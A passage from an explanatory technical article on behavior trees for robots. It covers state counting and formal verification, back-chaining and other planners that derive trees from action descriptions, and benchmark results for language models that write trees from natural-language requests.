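such states. The translation numbers them from 0 to *n* − 1. For each state and each input, it works out what the tree can do next and adds a transition to the matching number. If the tree leaves a choice open, such as which way to turn, there are several transitions for the same input, and a model checker has to follow them all. In the initial state, the root is active, every status is invalid and the blackboard has its starting values.

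The proof requires a finite set of blackboard values and a finite set of inputs. The cup robot's five yes-or-no facts meet the condition on inputs, but a battery voltage measured as an exact real number would not.

The Collatz tree meets the first condition only if the designer limits *x*. With a range from 1 to 100, the formula gives 5 × 1,024 × 100 = 512,000 states, but the designer must also decide what happens at 99, where the next number would be 298. In another example, Serbinowska and colleagues stop a counter at its maximum by writing min(999, *f* + 1) instead of *f* + 1. With a similar cap, the Collatz tree would no longer compute Collatz sequences. Similarly, if a limit on a robot's plan exists only in the checker's model, the proof applies to a different plan from the one the robot runs.

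### What unlimited integers make possible

Without a limit on its integers, a behavior tree can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states, an endless tape divided into cells that each hold one of finitely many symbols, and a head positioned over one cell. Each rule applies to one combination of internal state and symbol under the head, and specifies which symbol to write, which state to enter and whether to move the head left or right.

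The construction of Serbinowska and colleagues needs three blackboard entries. The first, *T*, stores the whole tape as one integer. With two symbols, 0 and 1, the tape is simply a binary number. The second, *h*, is the position of the head, and the third, *s*, is the internal state. Only *s* has a limited range. Each rule becomes a branch of three nodes:

```
Fallback (root)
├── Sequence: Rule 1
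│   ├── Condition: s = 1 and symbol at h is 0?
│   └── Action: Write 1 at h, set s to 2, move h left
├── Sequence: Rule 2
│   ├── Condition: ...
│   └── Action: ...
└── ...
```

Suppose the tape reads 101, so *T* = 5, and the head is over the middle cell, so *h* = 1, counting cells from the right starting at 0. The condition of Rule 1 uses arithmetic to read the symbol in that cell. Dividing 5 by 2¹ and rounding down gives 2, and the remainder of 2 divided by 2 is 0, so the symbol is 0. If *s* is 1, the rule applies. The action writes a 1 into the cell by adding 2¹ to *T*, which makes it 7, or 111 in binary. It then sets *s* to 2 and *h* to 2 and returns success, which ends the tick. Each tick carries out one step of the Turing machine. When no rule applies, every branch fails and the machine has stopped.

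Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every Turing machine and starting tape, whether the machine will ever stop. So no checker can decide, for every tree with unlimited integers, whether the tree ever reaches a particular state, such as one in which a robot hits a wall. Limiting the number of nodes doesn't help, because a tree with a fixed number of nodes can imitate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program written on its tape. The starting value of *T* determines what that tree computes.

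A checker can still prove some properties of some trees whose variables have unlimited ranges. BehaVerify, a verification tool by the same research group, accepts unlimited integers and real numbers, but its own verification modes need finite ranges. The alternative to those modes supports fewer kinds of property. All the models in the tool's paper (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *BehaVerify*) have finite ranges.

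For a practical check, the ranges of variables have to be small as well as finite. Many real programs have a finite number of states, but a single 64-bit integer in C++ has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, too many to list one by one. Integers in Python can grow until the computer runs out of memory.

### Counting the states of a drone

The BehaVerify paper uses a "drunken drone" as its main example. The drone flies over a grid of 20 × 20 squares and chooses a direction at random at every tick. When it happens to reach its goal, it gets a new one. Its tree has exactly the same shape as the Collatz tree:

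```
Fallback (root)
├── Sequence: Renew goal
│   ├── Condition: At goal?
│   └── Action: Request new goal
└── Action: Choose direction
```

The difference is that all of its variables have small ranges.

| Variable | Possible values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | North, south, east, west, none | 5 |
| New goal requested | Yes, no | 2 |
| Position of the drone | 20 columns, 20 rows | 400 |
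| Position of the goal | 20 columns, 20 rows | 400 |

The blackboard holds the direction and the request, so it has 5 × 2 = 10 possible combinations of values. The two positions belong to the environment and have 400 × 400 = 160,000 combinations. By the formula for *n*, the tree and its blackboard have at most 5 × 4⁵ × 10 = 51,200 states. Including the positions raises this upper bound to about 8.2 billion.

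A model checker can leave out most of these by recording the state only between ticks. No node is active then, and the next tick resets every status to invalid, so the checker doesn't need to record the active node or the statuses. This leaves 10 × 160,000 = 1.6 million combinations. BehaVerify also keeps a variable for each open choice within a tick, here the drone's direction, so its total can be a few times larger.

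Not all of the 1.6 million states are reachable. "Request new goal" always sets the direction to "none" and the request to "yes", while "Choose direction" always sets one of the four directions and "no". So only five of the ten blackboard combinations can occur after the first tick, which leaves at most 800,000 states. A few more are unreachable for other reasons. For example, a drone that has just flown north cannot be in the southernmost row.

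Each new variable multiplies the number of combinations by the number of values it can take. A battery gauge from 0 to 100 percent would raise the 1.6 million to about 162 million, and a 32-bit counter would raise it to almost 7 × 10¹⁵. A new node adds no combinations between ticks if it uses only existing variables and has no memory of its own. One of the test trees in the BehaVerify paper has 2,055 nodes but only 8,200 combinations, far fewer than the five-node drone tree has.

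Memory nodes add states because the checker has to record which children they will skip. For a more realistic drone, Serbinowska and colleagues took a tree with memory nodes, rewrote it in a more reactive style, and moved the necessary memory to the blackboard. This reduced the reachable states from about 7.5 million to about 95,000.

### Finite ticks, finite states and finite tasks

"Bounded" can mean that every tick of a plan ends, that the plan has finitely many states, or that the task ends. None of these properties guarantees the others.

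| Plan | Every tick ends | Finitely many states | The task ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collatz tree from 6, until *x* is 1 | Yes | Yes, although *x* has no limit | Yes, after eight ticks |
| Drunken drone, until it reaches its goal | Yes | Yes | Not in every run |
| Countdown by one per tick from any whole number a user enters | Yes | No | Yes |
| Endless repetition, within one tick, of an action that succeeds at once | No | Yes, if its variables are finite | No |

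In BehaVerify's model, every tick ends because each node runs at most once, in an order fixed by the tree. This assumes that leaves return immediately.

The standard "Repeat" decorator in BehaviorTree.CPP can loop inside a single tick. If it has no repetition limit and its child always succeeds immediately, the tick never ends. The root is then never ticked again, so even a top-priority battery check cannot run again. To avoid this, PickNik, a robotics software company, offers a replacement that allows at most one repetition per tick.

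A finite plan can run forever without finishing its task. The drone, for example, may keep flying north and then south without ever reaching its goal. BehaVerify returns such a run as a counterexample to the claim that the drone always reaches its goal. It also confirms the weaker property that the drone can still reach its goal from every reachable state.

The question is answerable when there are finitely many states, because a run that goes on forever must return to a state it has already visited. A checker can therefore find every way of missing the goal by looking for loops. The countdown example has infinitely many states, so someone has to prove by another argument that the number reaches zero.

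### A checklist for a plan file

BehaviorTree.CPP and PyTrees leave it to the designer to keep a plan finite. Someone who reviews a plan written for either library can check five points:

- Each blackboard entry has a small, finite set of values, and the plan itself enforces the limits.
- Each repetition and retry has a fixed limit, or nothing depends on its counter.
- No subtree contains itself, and no new nodes appear during the run.
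- Every script in the file keeps its variables within their limits.
- The reviewer has counted any memory that a node keeps outside the blackboard.

According to PyTrees' *Blackboards*, nodes register the blackboard entries they read or write, but mainly so that developers can trace which nodes use which entries. An entry can hold any Python object. In one example from the documentation, a leaf adds 1 to a counter at every tick. The counter starts at 3, the leaf succeeds once the counter exceeds 5, and the next start resets it, so it never goes above 6. The counter therefore has finitely many values, but a reviewer can discover this only by reading the leaf's code.

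BehaviorTree.CPP stores type information with its blackboard entries, but a type such as "integer" or "string" does not limit an entry to a small range of values. Since version 4.5.0, a node's inputs and outputs can even have the type "Any" (ROS, *Changelog for package behaviortree_cpp*, 2025). Each entry also has a timestamp and a 64-bit sequence number that changes whenever a node sets the entry (ROS, *blackboard.h*). A model of the plan can omit both unless the plan uses a node that reacts to updates, such as "SkipUnlessUpdated". In that case, a yes-or-no value for "updated since the last check" can usually replace them.

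**Counters and retry limits.** In BehaviorTree.CPP, a limit of −1 lets the "Repeat" and "RetryUntilSuccessful" nodes continue indefinitely. Since version 4.7.0, the retry node also rereads its limit in case a child has changed it, so a child can keep the retries going by repeatedly raising a finite limit.

PyTrees' *Source code for py_trees.decorators* also allows −1 for "Repeat", and its counter then grows with every success. The count no longer affects what the decorator returns, so it can safely be left out of a model. "Retry" has no such option and stops after the first failure if given −1, which could surprise someone converting a plan from BehaviorTree.CPP.

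A subtree that contains itself, directly or through another subtree, would make the full tree infinitely large. According to BehaviorTree.CPP's *Releases*, such plans used to crash the program while it was building the tree. Version 4.9.0 rejects them when it reads the file and limits the nesting depth to 256. In PyTrees, a program can insert and remove subtrees during a run, so the tree that runs may differ from the one a reviewer checked. The simplest rule is to forbid such changes or to check every new version of the tree before its first tick.

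A BehaviorTree.CPP plan file can contain short scripts that create and change blackboard entries. An example in the ROS documentation sets a text, two numbers and a color. Scripts can also join text, so a script that adds a letter to the same entry at every tick makes that entry grow without limit. Scripts can appear in `Script` nodes and, according to ROS's source code, in attributes of other nodes, such as `_onSuccess` or `_onHalted`. A reviewer should therefore search the whole file for assignments, which use `:=`.

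A variable that stays within its range in one version of a library may leave it in another. Before 4.9.0, BehaviorTree.CPP calculated A − B + C as A − (B + C), so 10 − 3 + 2 gave 5 instead of 9. In PyTrees, a decorator such as "EternalGuard" accepts any Python function as its condition, so a reviewer has to read the function itself.

A node can store data outside the blackboard, and any of that data that can affect a later action belongs in the state count. Several PyTrees decorators store such data. "OneShot" stores its child's final status and returns it at every later tick. "ForEach" stores its place in a sequence, which can be endless because the decorator accepts any Python iterable. "Timeout" stores a deadline and compares it with the computer's clock. To keep a model finite, a designer can replace the clock with a counter that stops at a fixed number of ticks, or let the checker try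 a timeout at every tick. The second option includes timeouts that come earlier than any real clock would allow, so some of its counterexamples may be impossible in practice.

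## Deriving a tree from goals and action descriptions

A planner is a program that works out which actions lead to a goal, and some planners output the plan as a behavior tree. The input is a goal and a list of actions, each with its preconditions and effects. Preconditions must be true before the action starts, and effects are the facts the action makes true or false. If all the facts are yes-or-no values, the plan stays finite.

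### Fetching a cup from behind a closed door

Suppose the cup robot is in the living room with an empty gripper, the cup is in the kitchen, and the kitchen door is closed. The goal is to hold the cup, and the robot has three actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp cup | At cup, hand empty | Holding cup | Hand empty |
| Go to cup | Door open | At cup | – |
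| Open door | Hand empty | Door open | At cup |

("Open door" includes the drive to the door, so the robot is not at the cup afterwards.)

In their textbook, Colledanchise and Ögren build such a tree backwards from the goal, a method known as back-chaining. The first tree has only one node, which tests the goal:

```
Condition: Holding cup?
```

This condition fails, so the planner expands it. The expansion step replaces a failed condition with a fallback that has two children. The first is the same condition. The second is a sequence of the preconditions of an action that achieves the condition, followed by the action itself. Here the action is "Grasp cup":

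```
Fallback
├── Condition: Holding cup?
└── Sequence
    ├── Condition: At cup?
    ├── Condition: Hand empty?
    └── Action: Grasp cup
```

The tree still fails, this time at "At cup?". "Go to cup" achieves that condition, so the planner expands it in the same way:

```
Fallback
├── Condition: Holding cup?
└── Sequence
    ├── Fallback
    │   ├── Condition: At cup?
    │   └── Sequence
    │       ├── Condition: Door open?
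    │       └── Action: Go to cup
    ├── Condition: Hand empty?
    └── Action: Grasp cup
```

Now "Door open?" fails, and "Open door" achieves it:

```
Fallback
├── Condition: Holding cup?
└── Sequence
    ├── Fallback
    │   ├── Condition: At cup?
    │   └── Sequence
    │       ├── Fallback
    │       │   ├── Condition: Door open?
    │       │   └── Sequence
    │       │       ├── Condition: Hand empty?
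    │       │       └── Action: Open door
    │       └── Action: Go to cup
    ├── Condition: Hand empty?
    └── Action: Grasp cup
```

At the next tick, "Hand empty?" succeeds, the robot starts to open the door, and the tree returns "running". The planner has finished. Without a new plan, the robot recovers from a dropped cup as before, and it skips opening the door if somebody else opens it first.

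When several actions achieve the same condition, each gets its own sequence under the same fallback. In the textbook's example, a burglar in a game can open an unlocked door, or break down a weak one if he has a crowbar. Colledanchise and Ögren advise starting the fallback with the action most likely to succeed, and starting each sequence with the precondition most likely to fail. *Combining Context Awareness and Planning to Learn Behavior Trees from Demonstration* (2021) gives each action a cost and adds only the one with the lowest cost. This keeps the tree smaller but leaves the robot no alternative if that action fails.

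### When one action undoes another

Suppose the robot should end up holding the cup with the door closed, and has a fourth action, "Close door", which doesn't need a free hand. The tree now starts as a sequence of two goal conditions, and their order matters. If "Door closed?" comes first, the robot opens the door to fetch the cup, finds the door open at the next tick, closes it again, and repeats this forever. If "Holding cup?" comes first, the robot fetches the cup and then closes the door.

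*Towards Blended Reactive Planning and Acting using Behavior Trees* (Colledanchise, Almeida and Ögren, 2016) deals with such conflicts by reordering branches. Its planner alternates between running the tree and extending it. It ticks the tree and expands a condition only when the tree returns failure, even in the middle of a task. In one example, a robot is carrying a cube to a goal area when an object blocks the only path. The planner adds a branch that removes the object, which requires an empty hand, but a tick reaches this branch only while the robot is holding the cube. The planner therefore moves the new branch to the left of the branch that picks up the cube. The robot then puts the cube down, clears the path and picks the cube up again.

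The method worked in simulations of a mobile robot that moves cubes and a two-armed robot that assembles a phone. However, Colledanchise and colleagues assume an order without conflicts exists and don't look for the best plan. In a textbook example, the robot picks up a clean object, then has to put it down because something else is still in the way.

### A planner that finds a tree whenever one exists

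Reordering cannot repair a plan that contains the wrong action. *BT Expansion* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a robot that must move a large crate to a large storage area. A small crate is in the way and could go to the large area or to a small one. The earlier planner put the small crate in the large area, which cleared the path but left no room for the large crate.

Their own planner avoids this mistake by expanding a whole set of facts at a time. To achieve a set *c*, it looks for an action *a* that makes at least one fact in *c* true and none of them false. The facts that must hold before the action are

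*cₐ* = pre(*a*) ∪ (*c* \ add(*a*))

where pre(*a*) contains the action's preconditions and add(*a*) the facts it makes true. In words, the robot needs the action's preconditions and every part of *c* that the action doesn't provide. For the closed door, this gives three expansions:

| Facts to achieve | Action | Facts needed before it |
|---|---|---|
| Holding cup | Grasp cup | At cup, hand empty |
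| At cup, hand empty | Go to cup | Door open, hand empty |
| Door open, hand empty | Open door | Hand empty |

Every condition in the last set is true at the start, so the planner stops. In the crate example, the large crate needs a clear path and a free large area. Moving the small crate to the large area would leave that area occupied, so the planner rejects that action and uses the small area.

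Cai and colleagues prove that the planner is sound, meaning that every tree it returns reaches the goal in finite time. If *cₐ* holds before the action, *c* holds after it, because the action either makes each fact in *c* true or leaves it true. Each new condition in the tree therefore leads to an earlier one, and eventually to the goal.

The planner is also provably complete, meaning that it finds a tree whenever the problem has a solution. If a series of actions solves the problem, every state along the way, including the initial state, satisfies some condition that the planner would add as it works backwards from the goal. Since there are finitely many states and the planner skips conditions it has already expanded, it also stops when no solution exists.

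Both proofs rest on several assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states.
- Every action finishes in finite time and has exactly the listed effects.
- An action is indivisible, so its preconditions stay true while it runs and its effects appear only at the end.

The planner's running time grows at worst in proportion to |*A*| |*S*| log |*S*|, where |*A*| is the number of actions and |*S*| the number of states. This is modest relative to the number of states, but 30 yes-or-no facts allow more than a billion states. *HBTP* (2024) gives the same formula for a planner that finds an optimal tree, and notes that the number of states can grow as fast as the factorial of the number of actions, which is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20 actions. HBTP therefore uses a language model to guide the search.

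Cai and colleagues compared tree sizes on ten sets of 1,000 random problems. The average tree size per set ranged from 35 to 430 nodes for their planner and from 86 to about 32,000 for the earlier one. Part of this gap comes from counting nodes, since one of their condition nodes can test many facts at once. Their planner can also continue after the tree covers the initial state. If it expands every condition, the tree works from every state that has a solution but can become very large.

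### Guarantees from the way subtrees fit together

Some guarantees depend only on how subtrees connect, so they also apply to trees that a person has written. The most useful one is that a sequence with a safety guard as its first child and a task as its second can keep the robot safe. Colledanchise and Ögren prove this for a guard that works from every state within some distance *d* of the states where it lets the task run. The guarantee then holds for any task that changes the state by less than *d* in one tick.

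Their example is a robot that never goes more than 100 units from its charger. On its way back, it covers one unit and uses 0.1 percent of its charge per step, so the return trip uses at most 10 percent. The guard sends it back when its charge reaches 20 percent. Even if one step of the task used almost 5 percent, the robot would start back with more than 15 percent and arrive with more than 5. Without the limit of 100 units, the task could take it too far away to get back on its remaining charge.

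A planner can therefore keep expanding the task without weakening the guard, provided it never moves a branch in front of the guard. *Combining Control Barrier Functions and Behavior Trees for Multi-Agent Underwater Coverage Missions* (2020) builds protection into the actions of underwater robots. It defines safety as keeping a function *h* at or above zero, and limits the robots to movements that do so. For example, *h* could be the distance to the nearest other robot minus the minimum allowed distance.

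One can show that a tree reaches its goal by showing that each subtree leads into the region where the next one works. Colledanchise and Ögren's humanoid robot has a fallback with three children, "Walk home", "Sit to stand" and "Lie down to sit up". Walking requires the robot to be standing, and standing up requires it to be sitting. If the robot starts on the floor, the third action gets it to a sitting position, the second gets it to its feet, and the first takes it home. The actions take at most 10, 4 and 10 seconds, so the robot gets home within 24 seconds from any of its starting positions.

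*Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (2022) proves a general version. It divides the possible states into regions according to which subtree is in control. The robot reaches the goal within *N*τ if the *N* regions can be numbered so that it only ever leaves a region for a higher-numbered one or the goal, and if it never stays in one region longer than a time τ. In the closed-door tree, the order is "Open door", "Go to cup", "Grasp cup". If each takes at most a minute, the robot has the cup within three minutes. If somebody closes the door on the way, the three-minute limit restarts from that moment.

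### How the guarantees fail

The numbering is impossible when a later action breaks something an earlier one achieved, as in the tree that tests "Door closed?" first. Kartašev, Salér and Ögren (2021), in *Improving the Performance of Backward Chained Behavior Trees that use Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "active constraint conditions" for the facts that an action must leave intact. They train each action by trial and error to reach its own subgoal while preserving these facts.

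A planner can also fail because its action descriptions are wrong. *CABTO* (2026) distinguishes an action's intended effect from its actual effect, and planning works only if the two agree. If the descriptions omitted that the small crate takes up the large area, the planner of Cai and colleagues could make the same mistake as the earlier planner. Or suppose the cup is too wide for the gripper, but "Grasp cup" returns success once the gripper has closed as far as it can. "Holding cup?" then fails at the next tick, and the robot retries forever. Colledanchise and colleagues suggest an extra precondition that blocks a failed action until some time has passed or the situation has changed. *Task Planning with Belief Behavior Trees* (2020) drops the assumption that effects are certain and calculates how likely each possible run is to succeed.

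Even when the list describes every action correctly, a tree can switch back and forth between actions without making progress. Suppose a spring closes the kitchen door ten seconds after the robot opens it, and the cup is a twenty-second drive away. The robot enters the kitchen and the door closes behind it. "Door open?" fails, so the robot turns back to open a door it no longer needs, and this happens on every attempt. The cause is that the precondition of "Go to cup" does not stay true while the action runs. Splitting "Go to cup" into two actions solves the problem. "Enter kitchen" requires an open door and makes "In kitchen" true, and "Drive to cup" requires only "In kitchen".

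A behavior tree can return to earlier subtrees and still reach its goal. Sprague and Ögren (2023) prove the first general theorem covering such trees in *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers*. Applying the theorem still requires showing that its conditions hold for the tree and robot in question.

### Planning for several robots

If each robot in a team plans alone, one may fail because it lacks an action that another has. *MRBTP* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the expansion algorithm so that every robot can work on every condition. In one example, a humanoid robot can make a fruit salad but cannot unload the fruit. When "Has fruit" comes up as a condition in its tree, the planner also tries to expand that condition for a four-legged robot, and adds a branch for unloading the package to that robot's tree.

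This planner succeeded in every trial in a simulated warehouse with four robots and only solvable tasks. Robots that planned separately with the 2021 algorithm also succeeded in every trial when they had identical actions, but their success rate was 12.4 percent when their actions partly differed and 4.6 percent when they had no actions in common.

Identical robots can replace one another after a failure, but they may all try to do the same thing. Each robot therefore broadcasts its current action, and the others plan as if that action had already succeeded. While one robot opens a door, another can walk towards the package behind it, but it waits before any action that needs the door to be open.

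The new planner is also sound and complete, but the proof assumes that only one robot acts at a time, in a fixed order of priority. Robots that act at the same time can block each other or leave the region that the plan covers. The researchers suggest letting the robots work in parallel and switching to one at a time when they get stuck. In a household simulation, planning exceeded a 60-second limit for two of three types of team. When a language model suggested useful series of actions and corrected them after feedback, planning took less than four seconds, plus about four seconds for each call to the model.

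*EmboTeam* (2026) uses one tree for the whole team instead. A parallel node ticks one subtree per robot, and a robot that depends on another waits for a signal. *LLM-HBT* (2025) gives a task to a single robot if that robot has all the necessary actions, and otherwise combines the actions of several robots.

### The work of describing actions

Few developers use any of these planners. In a survey for *Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems*, 67.6 percent of respondents used no planning algorithm. Only five respondents named back-chaining or planners that use PDDL, a standard language for describing actions and goals. In a related exercise, first-time users arranged all their nodes by hand because the researchers had found no algorithm easy enough to implement.

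*Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* (2026) puts a back-chaining planner inside a programming tool. The main obstacle it identifies is that writing down what every action needs and does takes substantial engineering work, and some information will always be missing.

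## Having a language model write the plan

A language model can write a tree from a request in ordinary language and a list of the robot's skills, which is much less than a planner needs. However, the tree comes with no proof that it reaches its goal. Most systems therefore check the tree with a validator, a program that rejects a plan with bad syntax, unknown skills or wrong parameters before it runs.

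### From a request to a running tree

Suppose somebody asks the cup robot to look for the cup in the kitchen, then in the living room, and to pick it up if it finds it. The procedure has six steps:

1. A developer describes the robot's skills.
2. The developer chooses a text format for the plan.
3. A language model receives the request, the skills and the format, and writes a plan.
4. A validator checks the plan.
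5. If the plan has errors, the model receives a list of them and tries again.
6. An executor runs the plan.

For this request, the robot needs three skills.

| Skill | Parameter | Succeeds | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate | A location | When the robot arrives | If there is no route |
| Detect | An object | If the camera finds the object | If it does not |
| Pick | An object | When the gripper holds the object | If the grasp fails |

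Unlike an action description for a planner, this table omits facts such as the robot needing an empty hand to pick something up. The model has to supply them from its general knowledge.

The language model must write the plan as text that a program can read. Many systems use the XML files of BehaviorTree.CPP. *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision* (Adami, Tubaldo and colleagues, 2026) uses JSON with a short grammar. Each inner node has a type (sequence, selector or parallel) and a list of children, and each leaf has a name from the skill library and a list of arguments. A node also can't have a child of its own type, because language models sometimes produce endless nesting.

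A good answer to the request looks like this:

```
Sequence (root)
├── Fallback: Find cup
│   ├── Sequence: Kitchen
│   │   ├── Action: Navigate to kitchen
│   │   └── Action: Detect cup
│   └── Sequence: Living room
│       ├── Action: Navigate to living room
│       └── Action: Detect cup
└── Action: Pick cup
```

The validator accepts this tree because all its skills, locations and objects are known. It would also accept a version in which "Find cup" is a sequence. In that version, the robot gives up if the cup is not in the kitchen. If the cup is there, the robot finds it, drives on to the living room anyway, and fails because there is no second cup.

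Even the tree above works only if the root and "Find cup" are memory nodes. Otherwise, a robot that has searched the kitchen and set off for the living room would turn back at the next tick, and repeat this forever. If the format makes memory a yes-or-no setting, a tree with the wrong value is still valid.

### What each route requires

The simplest approach is to prompt a general-purpose model. Cao and Lee (2023), in *Robot Behavior-Tree-Based Task Generation with Large Language Models*, did this without predefined skills. Their method can be applied to new kinds of task, but a leaf may name something the robot can't do. Ao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM as BT-Planner*, applied language models to assembly tasks, which have many steps and complex relations between parts. Whoever writes such a prompt has to know the robot's skills and keep the prompt up to date.

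A small model that can run on the robot's own computer can also be fine-tuned, meaning trained further on examples of the task. *BTGenBot* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2024) fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters on about 600 trees from open-source robot projects. On nine test tasks, trees written without an example in the prompt consistently failed, mostly because the parameters in the trees had the wrong format. With one example, the better model solved four tasks. A clean-up program that deleted unknown actions and surplus parameters raised this to seven, though deleting an action could remove a step that the task needs.

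Their next model, in *BTGenBot-2* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026), has only a billion parameters. To train it, they started from 570 of the same trees and had GPT-4o mini write variations, then variations of those. GPT-4o mini also described each new tree in words and listed its actions, which gave 5,204 training examples. They also built a benchmark of 52 simulated tasks, 32 in navigation and 20 in handling objects. The 16 hard tasks include new actions and recovery from faults, and are deliberately different from the trees in the original collection. Every model received the task and the list of available actions.

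| Model | All 52 tasks, no example | All 52 tasks, one example | 16 hard tasks, no example | 16 hard tasks, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTGenBot-2 | 44 | 48 | 12 | 14 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 37 | 44 | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 34 | 41 | 5 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 34 | 44 | 4 | 8 |
| BTGenBot | 30 | 37 | 7 | 7 |

The small model's lead comes almost entirely from the hard tasks. On the other 36 tasks, with one example, it solved 34, GPT-5 Thinking solved 35 and Claude Opus 4.1 solved all 36. The team that trained the small model also designed the tasks, so a benchmark from another group would be a stronger test.

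The published success rates of 90 and 98 percent are for a version with error recovery, which rejects faulty trees and has the model rewrite them. It can also replace part of a tree after a failure during the run. With error recovery, Claude Opus 4.1 improved from 34 to 40 tasks without an example and from 44 to 46 with one. BTGenBot-2 takes 5 to 11 seconds per tree on an older graphics card with 8 GB of memory when the prompt contains no example. On physical robots, it solved 17 of the 18 easy tasks within three attempts.

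Fine-tuning helps most when the prompt contains no example, as a swarm robotics study shows. *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) turns spoken or typed commands into trees for a group of simulated robots, such as a command to wander until they detect a target, approach it and turn red. A filter first rejects unsafe commands. The prompt lists every permitted action and condition, and a parser rejects any tree that contains anything else. A model with 10 billion parameters wrote no valid trees without an example, 86 percent with one and 94 percent with two. After fine-tuning on 2,063 synthetic examples, the figures were 72, 92 and 98 percent. Majeed and Majid did not measure how often the swarm completed its task.

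Language models are trained on far more program code than behavior trees, which is a reason to let them write code first. In *Code-BT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) have the model write a program and then extract its actions and control logic to build the tree. According to Salfity, Anderson and Pryor, whose own system appears below, the program is Python code that must follow certain rules, and a parser translates it into XML. A designer has to maintain the library of functions the code may call, and the model usually needs several rounds of feedback. Zhang and colleagues report that their method improved the language models' performance by 16.67 to 29.17 percent.

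*Integrating Intent Understanding and Optimal Behavior Planning for Behavior Tree Generation* describes a hybrid system in which the language model only translates the request into a goal, written as a logical formula, and a symbolic planner expands that goal into a tree. If the action descriptions are correct, the tree reaches the stated goal, but that goal may be wrong if the model misunderstood the request.

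| Route | What people have to prepare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | A prompt with the skills, the format and usually an example | The prompt can fall behind changes to the robot |
| Fine-tuned small model | Hundreds or thousands of trees with descriptions, and the training itself | New kinds of node may require retraining |
| Code translated into a tree | A function library, rules for the code and a translator | The library needs upkeep, and the model several attempts |
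| Goal for a symbolic planner | Preconditions and effects of every action | Describing actions takes work, and planning can be slow |

### Letting the robot supply the rules

On all of these routes, somebody has to copy the robot's abilities into a prompt, a training set, a library or a planner. That is difficult if the robot's software comes from a supplier who doesn't publish the code. Salfity, Anderson and Pryor (2026), in *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent*, let the robot itself provide the information. A coding agent, which is a language model that can call tools, queries a server on the robot for a "contract" with up to three parts:

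- the skill library, with each skill's parameters and the conditions under which it succeeds, fails or keeps running
- the permitted control-flow nodes
- optional templates for common patterns, such as trying one location after another until an object turns up.

The server offers five tools. Three return the parts of the contract, one submits a finished tree, and one lists the names of known rooms, locations and objects, but not where each object is. The agent can arrange skills and fill in their parameters, but it can't change the code behind them, so all the logic it adds is in the tree.

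The validator on the robot checks that the text forms a tree, that every control-flow node is on the permitted list, that every leaf is a known skill, and that the parameters have the right types. If a tree fails, the agent receives specific error messages and may retry up to five times. The agent writes one complete tree per request and doesn't revise it during the run.

Salfity and colleagues tested two models inside the same agent program, Claude Code. Sonnet 4.6 is a commercial model from Anthropic, and Gemma4:31b is a much smaller open model that runs on a local computer. The simulated robot had six skills for moving around and handling objects. Of the 110 tasks, 60 tested different plan structures and 50 tested different wordings. A program compared the simulated world before and after each run to determine whether the robot had succeeded.

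| Model | Templates | 60 structure tasks: valid at first attempt | 60 structure tasks: successful | 50 wording tasks: valid at first attempt | 50 wording tasks: successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | No | 98% | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 100% | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma4:31b | No | 85% | 50% | 92% | 50% |
| Gemma4:31b | Yes | 90% | 83% | 90% | 82% |

Without templates, the gap between Gemma's valid and successful trees on the structure tasks was 35 percentage points. Most of the gap came from tasks in which the robot had to search. The next table shows how many of the 12 tasks of each type succeeded.

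| Type of task | Sonnet, no templates | Sonnet, templates | Gemma, no templates | Gemma, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to a place and pick up an object | 12 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Search two places and pick up the object | 10 | 12 | 4 | 10 |
| Search, then place the object elsewhere | 10 | 12 | 0 | 7 |
| Search, pick up and return | 12 | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Pick up at a known place and put down | 12 | 10 | 10 | 11 |

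A search needs a fallback, as in the cup example, and Gemma often failed to build a working one from the list of skills and nodes alone. The templates supply this structure. Three of them cover detecting and picking up an object, searching several places for one, and searching for one and then delivering it, and these closely match the test tasks. The gain therefore measures how much a template helps when the developer has foreseen the task. Templates may help much less with less familiar tasks.

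The wording of a request also affected success. Without templates, both models succeeded on all ten simple paraphrases. But when a request said to search the second place "only if needed", Sonnet succeeded on eight of ten tasks and Gemma on two. With templates, Sonnet succeeded on all ten and Gemma on six.

The physical tests used a wheeled robot with the Nav2 navigation system, a camera-based detector and BehaviorTree.CPP. The 14 tasks ranged from driving to a kitchen entrance to patrolling a hallway and turning to face anyone who appeared. For a task with three navigation attempts, the researchers blocked the robot three times and checked whether it backed up, waited, retried and finally returned to the laboratory. They judged success by eye and gave half a point when the behavior was slightly wrong, for example when the robot spun continuously instead of panning back and forth.

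Every physical task ended up with a valid tree, though a few needed one retry. Without templates, Sonnet received full marks on all 14 tasks and Gemma scored 13.5 points. Templates didn't improve these results. With templates, Sonnet's score on the four missions with several phases fell from 4 to 2.5 and Gemma's from 3.5 to 3. Salfity and colleagues conclude that the benefit of templates depends on the task and the skills. With so few tasks, small differences between the versions mean little.

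Sonnet took 50 to 70 seconds to write and submit a tree. Gemma, running on a computer with four professional graphics cards, took 130 to 140 seconds. They spent much of that time finding the tools and reading the contract. In early tests, an agent that already knew the contract took 5 to 10 seconds.

Salfity and colleagues show that a contract is enough for a strong model to write working trees. They didn't test whether querying a robot works better than a prompt with the same information, because they were interested in users who don't have that information.

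### Requests beyond the robot's abilities

Ten further requests required abilities the robot lacked, such as speaking, counting objects or following somebody continuously. The right response was to decline without trying to write a tree. In simulation, Sonnet declined seven and Gemma declined five. On the physical robot, each model declined seven.

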